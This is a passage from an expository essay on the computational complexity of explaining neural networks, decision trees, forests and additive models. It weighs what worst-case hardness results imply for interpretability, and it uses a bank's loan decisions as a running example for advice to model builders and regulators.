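To test whether this still holds after training, they trained small networks on the MNIST digits, took planes through the origin and two training images, and counted the regions in each plane. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. Over 20 passes through the data, it fell slightly and then recovered, but it never grew exponentially.

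They then tried to produce more regions by making networks memorise random labels. In one test, a network of three layers of 32 units was trained on digits with some of the labels randomised, and the number of regions along a line stayed close to the predicted 96. In another, the same kind of network had to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, for which the prediction is 96²/2 = 4,608 regions. The count rose with the amount to memorise, but never beyond a small multiple of the starting value, and changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference. This is direct evidence that training does not produce the extreme networks of the worst-case theory, at least for networks of this size. The evidence is old, however, and comes from networks with around a hundred units, whereas De Palma and colleagues have since tested verifiers on a network with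 about 230,000.

The theorem does not fully cover trained networks either. Its constant depends on how steep the network's functions are and how concentrated its biases are, and Hanin and Rolnick note that these quantities are not guaranteed to stay bounded during training. They also did not check the details for convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights in many places.

### Whether fewer patterns make sufficiency checks easy

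A small number of regions helps when a check has one or two free features. If those features are continuous and 4,608 regions cover all their values, a program can complete the check by solving one small linear problem per region. But a useful explanation of an image fixes a few dozen pixels and leaves hundreds free, and the bound grows very quickly with the number of free features.

For a network with 784 input pixels and 96 units, Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the number of regions is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, because there are fewer units than inputs. This equals the number of possible on-off patterns, so the theorem rules nothing out. With 20 features and 1,000 units, the bound is about 4 × 10⁴¹ regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but far more than a computer could list. If those features are binary, running the network on all 1,048,576 inputs is much quicker than listing regions.

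The number of patterns also does not distinguish hard networks from easy ones. The vertex-cover networks have a single hidden layer, so each unit divides the input space along a flat boundary. Boundaries in random positions produce the largest possible number of regions, so a vertex-cover network has no more regions than a random network with the same number of units and inputs. Queries about it are hard because of how the regions fit together, which the count does not measure.

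The evidence is more relevant to the restricted checks that verifiers perform on images, in which each pixel may change only slightly. If few boundaries lie near a typical image, few units switch and the verifier has fewer cases to check. The counts along lines suggest that boundaries are not densely packed around training images. But hundreds of pixels can change at once, so even for these checks, extending the results from lines to a sufficiency check is conjecture.

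### Training a network to explain itself

Another approach is to change the training rather than ask whether ordinary training avoids the hard cases. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) trains a network with a second output that marks a set of input features as the reason for its prediction. Training jointly rewards a correct prediction, the same prediction when only the marked features keep their values, and a small number of marked features. The unmarked features can take a fixed default value, random values, or the most damaging values within a small distance of the originals, and each choice trains for a different kind of sufficiency.

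One run of the network then produces both a decision and a proposed reason, whereas a solver-based method would make hundreds of calls. Bassan, Eliav and Gur report smaller reasons than those from competing methods applied after training, at comparable predictive accuracy. The loss of accuracy will depend on the task, because a network that must decide from few features cannot use weak evidence spread over many.

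Training of this kind makes sufficient sets more likely but does not prove that any particular set suffices. A bank that wants a guarantee still needs a verifier to check the marked set. This takes one check per decision instead of one per feature, but the check is coNP-complete, so the worst case remains. Training changes the distribution of models, and the bank can measure the effect by counting how many proposed reasons the verifier confirms in a given time.

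### Unlikely properties and short explanations

A more ambitious idea is that if a model has a sufficiently surprising property, there must be an explanation for it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment theory, stated this as a precise conjecture in 2025. The name "no-coincidence" comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it.

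The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. The property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros, and for a random circuit each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output, so we would expect about 1,024 of them to do so. The chance that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴, so a circuit with the property almost certainly has some structure that prevents such outputs.

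According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that takes a circuit and a text of polynomial length. For every circuit with the property, some text makes the checker accept, while for at least 99% of random circuits, no text does. The text serves as an explanation, but it need not be a proof, because the checker may also accept some circuits that lack the property.

This leniency keeps the conjecture from conflicting with the hardness theorems. "No input does this" is a coNP statement, like "no completion changes the decision", and most theorists believe such statements do not always have short proofs. The conjecture requires only text that separates the structured circuits from nearly all random ones. If NP and coNP were equal, short proofs would exist and the conjecture would follow, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP.

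The hope is that properties of trained networks, such as high accuracy, are just as unlikely under random weights and therefore also have short explanations. This extrapolates from one property of one kind of circuit. Even if it is correct, the conjecture guarantees only that a short explanation exists, and finding it could take exponential time.

### What an average-case theorem would need

All the arguments for optimism depend on the assumption that nobody chose the weights to make the model hard to explain, so worst-case complexity becomes relevant again if the model comes from an untrusted supplier.

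For models trained in good faith, Artelt and colleagues want average-case analysis to cover formulations that accept good but imperfect counterfactuals, such as the combined score in their inapproximability theorem. They also ask which quantities, such as the number of features or model size, are the bottleneck, and how good the popular heuristics are formally. They found little such work in their survey. Most known results concern exact explanations and binary features, plausibility has been analysed in only one of its many formulations, and there are no complexity results for counterfactuals that respect cause and effect.

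To prove an average-case theorem about trained networks, theorists would have to define a distribution of datasets that grows with the number of features, describe what the optimiser does to random initial weights on such data, and bound the computation needed to answer a query about the resulting network. They could begin with artificial data, such as two overlapping clusters of points, but would then need evidence that loan records behave similarly.

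Until then, the bank can estimate an average for its own case by training 100 networks on the same records with different random seeds and running the same queries on each. If none of the 100 exceeds the time limit, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of networks trained this way would exceed it on those queries. The estimate no longer applies if the bank changes its data, architecture or queries.

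## What hardness results show about interpretability

Several papers call whole classes of models uninterpretable because some explanation query is computationally hard for the class. If that inference were sound, the bank could reject neural networks and large forests before training any.

### From "hard to explain" to "uninterpretable"

Claims linking hardness to interpretability have been worded more strongly since 2020. Barceló and colleagues claimed only that one class can be more c-interpretable than another for a particular query. They "do not claim" that this is the right notion of interpretability, and present their work as a test of whether a formal notion agrees with folk wisdom about a subjective one. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021), Audemard, Bellart and colleagues called the set of queries that a class can answer in polynomial time its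 "computational intelligibility", and acknowledged that intelligibility has no agreed meaning. By 2024, Bassan and colleagues were summarising the 2020 approach more strongly, saying that if an explanation is intractable to compute, "the model is regarded as uninterpretable". *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* contains almost the same sentence.

This summary goes further than the original definition, which can rank class A as more c-interpretable than class B but sets no threshold below which B counts as uninterpretable. The definition also compares classes, while "the model" suggests a single trained one. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* does separate its "computational interpretability" from human understanding. With that qualification, "uninterpretable" means only "hard to explain in the worst case", and the claim is not in dispute. But readers who drop the qualification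 will take the word to mean, as it ordinarily does, that people cannot understand the model.

An example from Audemard and colleagues shows how far apart the two senses can be. They score each class on nine queries. Three ask for explanations, and six let the owner check the model, for instance by testing whether a higher income can ever turn an acceptance into a rejection. Decision trees can answer all nine in polynomial time. Decision lists can answer none unless P = NP. Yet one of the models in the same paper is this decision list for recognising a common hollyhock:

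1. If the foliage is deciduous and the leaves are heart-shaped, answer yes.
2. If the foliage is not deciduous, answer no.
3. If the flowers are large and the stem is light green, answer yes.
4. Otherwise, answer no.

A person can read this list in a few seconds and answer all nine queries by checking the 16 possible plants. The class scores zero because of much longer lists that encode logical formulas. In such a list, each clause becomes a rule that outputs no if all the clause's literals are false, and a final rule outputs yes if no earlier rule applies. The list therefore outputs yes for some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

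Ordyniak and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion, that complexity determines which explanation methods can scale to real systems and which are "doomed to computational intractability". A polynomial-time algorithm with a small exponent shows that a method can scale. Hardness is weaker evidence that a method cannot scale. Recognising a subset-minimal reason is DP-complete for forests, yet solvers explain many trained forests of 100 trees in under a second.

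### A small network against a large tree

Suppose the bank must choose between a ReLU network with 12 yes-or-no features and a decision tree with 40, and wants to give every applicant a minimum sufficient reason. The tree belongs to the higher-ranked class, because this query is NP-complete for trees and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks.

Exhaustive search is faster for the network, which has 12 features, than for the tree, which has 40. A lookup table like the one for the two-of-three model would have 3¹², or 531,441, entries, one for each partial input, and filling it would take 4,096 runs of the network. Explaining a decision would then take at most 4,096 lookups, one for each subset of the applicant's features. The tree needs no table, but its features have about 1.1 × 10¹² subsets. Testing them all for one applicant would take about 13 days at a million sufficiency checks per second.

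| | Network with 12 features | Tree with 40 features |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the query for the class | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |
| Preparation | 531,441 table entries | none |
| Sets to test per applicant | 4,096 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |

The class ranking is still correct about how computation grows with model size. If the network also had 40 features, its table would have about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ entries. If the tree had only 12 features, it would have the same 4,096 subsets as the network, and each check would visit each node at most once. But the bank is comparing two models of different sizes, which the ranking does not take into account.

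The 13 days are a poor measure of the tree's difficulty because they come from an inefficient algorithm. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, treat the search for explanations as a hitting set problem. A set of features guarantees acceptance if an accepted applicant's values for those features contradict at least one test on every path to rejection. Suppose the tree has 60 leaves and ten of them reject. A program can go through the 40 features one at a time and record, for each of the 1,024 sets of rejecting leaves, the fewest features that rule out that set. This takes about 41,000 steps, which is less work than building the network's table.

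The same method would not work for a tree with 1,000 rejecting leaves, because it would have to record 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets. The bank would have to give the problem to a solver and time it instead. Neither the complexity class nor the number of features can determine which of two particular models is easier to explain.

### How the verdict changes with the question

Even a ranking of model classes depends on the query. Finding minimum sufficient reasons is easier for perceptrons than for trees, but counting completions is easier for trees. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a more robust definition would have to avoid relying on particular queries. They leave that definition to future research.

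A small change in how an explanation is defined can change how hard it is to find. For decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, but finding a subset-minimal one, from which no feature can be dropped, takes polynomial time. The perfect score that Audemard and colleagues give trees depends on this difference, because their nine queries include finding a subset-minimal reason but not the smallest one.

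The "minimum-cardinality explanation" on their list is a different query, which finds how many of the input's 1s can become 0 together without changing the decision. For the rule "accept if features 1 and 2 are equal" and the input (1,1), both 1s can become 0 because the rule also accepts (0,0), so the minimum-cardinality explanation contains no 1s. The only sufficient reason contains both features, since changing either one alone leads to rejection.

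Specialists can confuse these queries too. A survey by Artelt and colleagues lists finding minimum sufficient reasons as polynomial for decision trees, citing Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who proved this only for subset-minimal reasons. A bank relying on the survey could promise applicants the shortest possible reasons, believing that a fast algorithm always finds them.

One everyday question can also have several formal versions, which can differ in complexity. Artelt and colleagues discuss semifactual explanations, which tell people what could have been different without changing the outcome, such as "we would have accepted you even if your income had been lower". Some researchers formalise this as finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is NP-complete for decision diagrams. Alfano and colleagues (2025) instead look for the largest change that leaves the decision the same, which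 takes polynomial time for decision diagrams. For the input (1,1) under the equality rule, the largest such change alters both features, although altering either one alone would change the decision. The easier query gives a weaker guarantee because it describes only one alternative input, whereas a sufficient reason covers every input that shares the features it fixes.

### How the verdict changes with the input

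For generalised additive models, the result also depends on which values the features can take. The functions that these models add up can be smooth curves, neural networks or boosted trees. *Additive Models Explained* reports these results, among others:

| Query | A few listed values per feature, any functions | Continuous features, smooth curves | Continuous features, neural networks or boosted trees |
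|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Whether a feature never matters | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Shapley values for a score | polynomial time | polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Shapley values for a decision | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Sufficiency is easy to check in an additive model if a program can find the lowest and highest values of each feature's function. To test whether some features guarantee acceptance, the program adds their contributions to the lowest possible contribution of every free feature. If the bank records income in 20 bands, finding income's lowest contribution takes 20 evaluations. If income is continuous and its function is a smooth curve, the program can find the lowest value with calculus. If the function is a neural network, finding its lowest value can be hard even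 with only one input.

Continuous values make it easier to decide whether a feature ever matters. In the perceptron from the section on model classes, with weights 4, 6, 10 and 1 and bias −9, the last feature matters only if the others contribute exactly 8, which is impossible with binary features. If the features can take any value between 0 and 1, half of the first weight and all of the second add up to 8, and the last feature then decides the output. Continuous contributions can add up to any total between their minimum and maximum. Unless the model always gives the same answer, any feature whose contribution varies will therefore matter for some input, so a program can decide whether a feature matters by checking only that feature's function.

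The last two rows show that explaining a score can be much easier than explaining the decision based on it. Suppose a bank uses a linear score with weights 5, 2, 2 and 1, and each feature is independently 1 for half of all applicants and 0 for the rest. An applicant with four 1s scores 10, the average is 5, and the Shapley values are half the weights: 2.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. If the bank accepts everyone above a threshold, a feature's effect on the decision depends on how close the other features bring the total to that threshold, so this formula no longer works. The bank could explain the score instead, but this would not tell rejected applicants which features led to their rejection.

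### Explanations that nobody can read

A more basic objection is that interpretability concerns people, and none of these queries refers to a person. On this view, a fast algorithm is of little use if people cannot understand its output. Barceló and colleagues concede that most definitions tie interpretability to human judgement, and cite Tim Miller's work on applying social science research about explanation to AI. Audemard and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton on the lack of an agreed meaning of the term. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* contrasts its approach with the more common emphasis on human understanding, for which it cites Cynthia Rudin and colleagues.

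For example, suppose a perceptron accepts if at least 50 of its 100 features are 1. For the all-ones input, a program can rank the features and return a minimum sufficient reason almost instantly. Perceptrons are the easiest class in the 2020 comparison for this query, but the reason contains 50 features, and few applicants could make sense of a list that long. By contrast, if a network based every decision on a single feature, its explanations would be easy to read even if a verifier needed days to prove them correct.

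The objection also applies to decision trees, the standard example of an interpretable model. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva quote the statistician Leo Breiman as saying that trees "rate an A+" on interpretability. They measure interpretability by how short the explanations are, and conclude that trees can "hardly be deemed interpretable" in some settings. One of their examples is the rule "accept if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or 3 and 4 are, and so on". With 20 features, an applicant might have both features in the last pair but only the first in every other pair. The tree tests all 20 features before accepting this applicant, although the last two are enough to justify the decision. Removing any node would make the tree less accurate, so the extra tests are not a sign that it was badly built.

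Trees trained on real data often have the same problem. Izza and colleagues used two tree-learning tools on public datasets and found that, for many datasets, most paths contained unnecessary features. In some trees, such paths covered up to 98% of all possible inputs. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that even optimal trees can have paths with unnecessary features.

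Decision trees score perfectly in Audemard and colleagues' assessment and poorly in Izza and colleagues'. The results are compatible because the first score measures how quickly a program can answer queries, and the second measures how much a person has to read if the path serves as the explanation. Fast computation helps the reader here, since a polynomial-time algorithm can cut the path in the example from 20 features to two by removing redundant ones. It cannot shorten the perceptron's list of 50 features, because all of them are necessary.

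When explanations must be exact and a program must produce them in large numbers, defenders of the complexity approach can rightly reply that a readable explanation is no use if nobody can compute it. If the bank must give each of 10,000 applicants a provably minimum change, it needs a program that finishes on its own network, however clear the explanations would be. But hardness for the class does not establish that computing explanations for that particular network takes a lot of computation.

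The reply is less convincing when people can read the whole model, as with the hollyhock list, or will accept an approximate answer. One run of the model confirms that an approximate counterfactual works, so the only risk is that a smaller change exists. Nobody knows an equally quick test for sufficient reasons on networks, and the reasons that Anchors produced for images were usually insufficient.

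### Advice for people who build models

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* recommends using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. The worst-case analysis supports this advice for very small forests, but not for forests of ordinary size. For example, a forest of 20 trees with 80 leaves each and a forest of 100 trees with 16 leaves each both have 1,600 leaves, but the first has up to about 10³⁸ combinations of leaves and the second up to about 10¹²⁰. Both limits are too large to guarantee anything in practice, so the bank would have to train both forests and time a solver on each.

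The advice may also conflict with what human readers need. Izza and colleagues mention recent work that links the interpretability of trees to how shallow they are. A deep tree is a problem for someone who reads its paths, but less so for someone who sees only the short reason a program extracts. The bank therefore has to decide who will read the paths and who will read only the extracted reasons before it chooses a depth.

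*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* also warns that including even a few linear models can make an ensemble much harder to explain. This warning is based on a lower bound whose proof uses very large weights, so it justifies testing such an ensemble but not rejecting it. The paper also suggests converting queries about tree ensembles into clique problems, for which good heuristics exist. Only experiments can show whether those heuristics work well on the graphs that trained forests produce.

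Advice based on upper bounds is safer. *Additive Models Explained* recommends dividing continuous features into bands, which many people who build additive models already do. With 30 features and 20 bands each, evaluating every function at every band takes 600 steps. Checking sufficiency and finding minimum changes are then fast, even if the functions are neural networks. This holds for every additive model with these bands, so the bank would not need to test the speed again after retraining. However, the model treats all incomes in the same band alike, which may reduce its accuracy, and only a test on the bank's data can measure that loss.

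The paper also suggests rounding the model's coefficients. This makes it feasible to compute completion counts and Shapley values for decisions when each feature has a few listed values. The running time grows with the size of the rounded numbers, so the bank still has to find out how much precision its model needs.

### Advice for regulators

Suppose a regulator required every bank to tell rejected applicants the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. The worst-case result implies that, if P ≠ NP, no program can find that change quickly for every ReLU network, so the regulator could not approve one tool and expect it to work for all banks. The result does not imply that the regulator should ban ReLU networks, because a bank whose network has only 12 yes-or-no features could easily comply by running it on all 4,096 possible inputs.

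Artelt and colleagues suggest that their survey can help decision makers judge whether counterfactual explanations suit a particular use. For classes with fast algorithms, a regulator could use the survey to support a general rule, such as accepting decision trees of reasonable size for finding minimum changes without testing each one. For classes where the query is hard, the regulator would need evidence about the model in use. For example, a bank could run its explanation program on 3,000 randomly chosen past applications. If every run finished within the time limit, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar applications would exceed it.

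Artelt and colleagues also propose asking for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the best one. This would make compliance easier to audit, since an auditor could test a suggested change with one run of the model. Confirming that no smaller change works takes longer, especially for large suggestions. With 50 yes-or-no features, a suggestion that changes four leaves 20,875 smaller changes to try, which is feasible, but one that changes 11 leaves about 13.4 billion, which is much harder. A regulator could therefore require proof that small suggestions are minimal and accept larger ones if they work.

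A suggestion can pass all these tests and still be useless to the applicant, such as "be ten years younger". Artelt and colleagues call the lack of complexity results for causal counterfactuals "alarming", because real applications need changes that people can make and that have the intended effects. If a regulation required such changes, a bank could not learn from the existing theorems how hard it is to comply.
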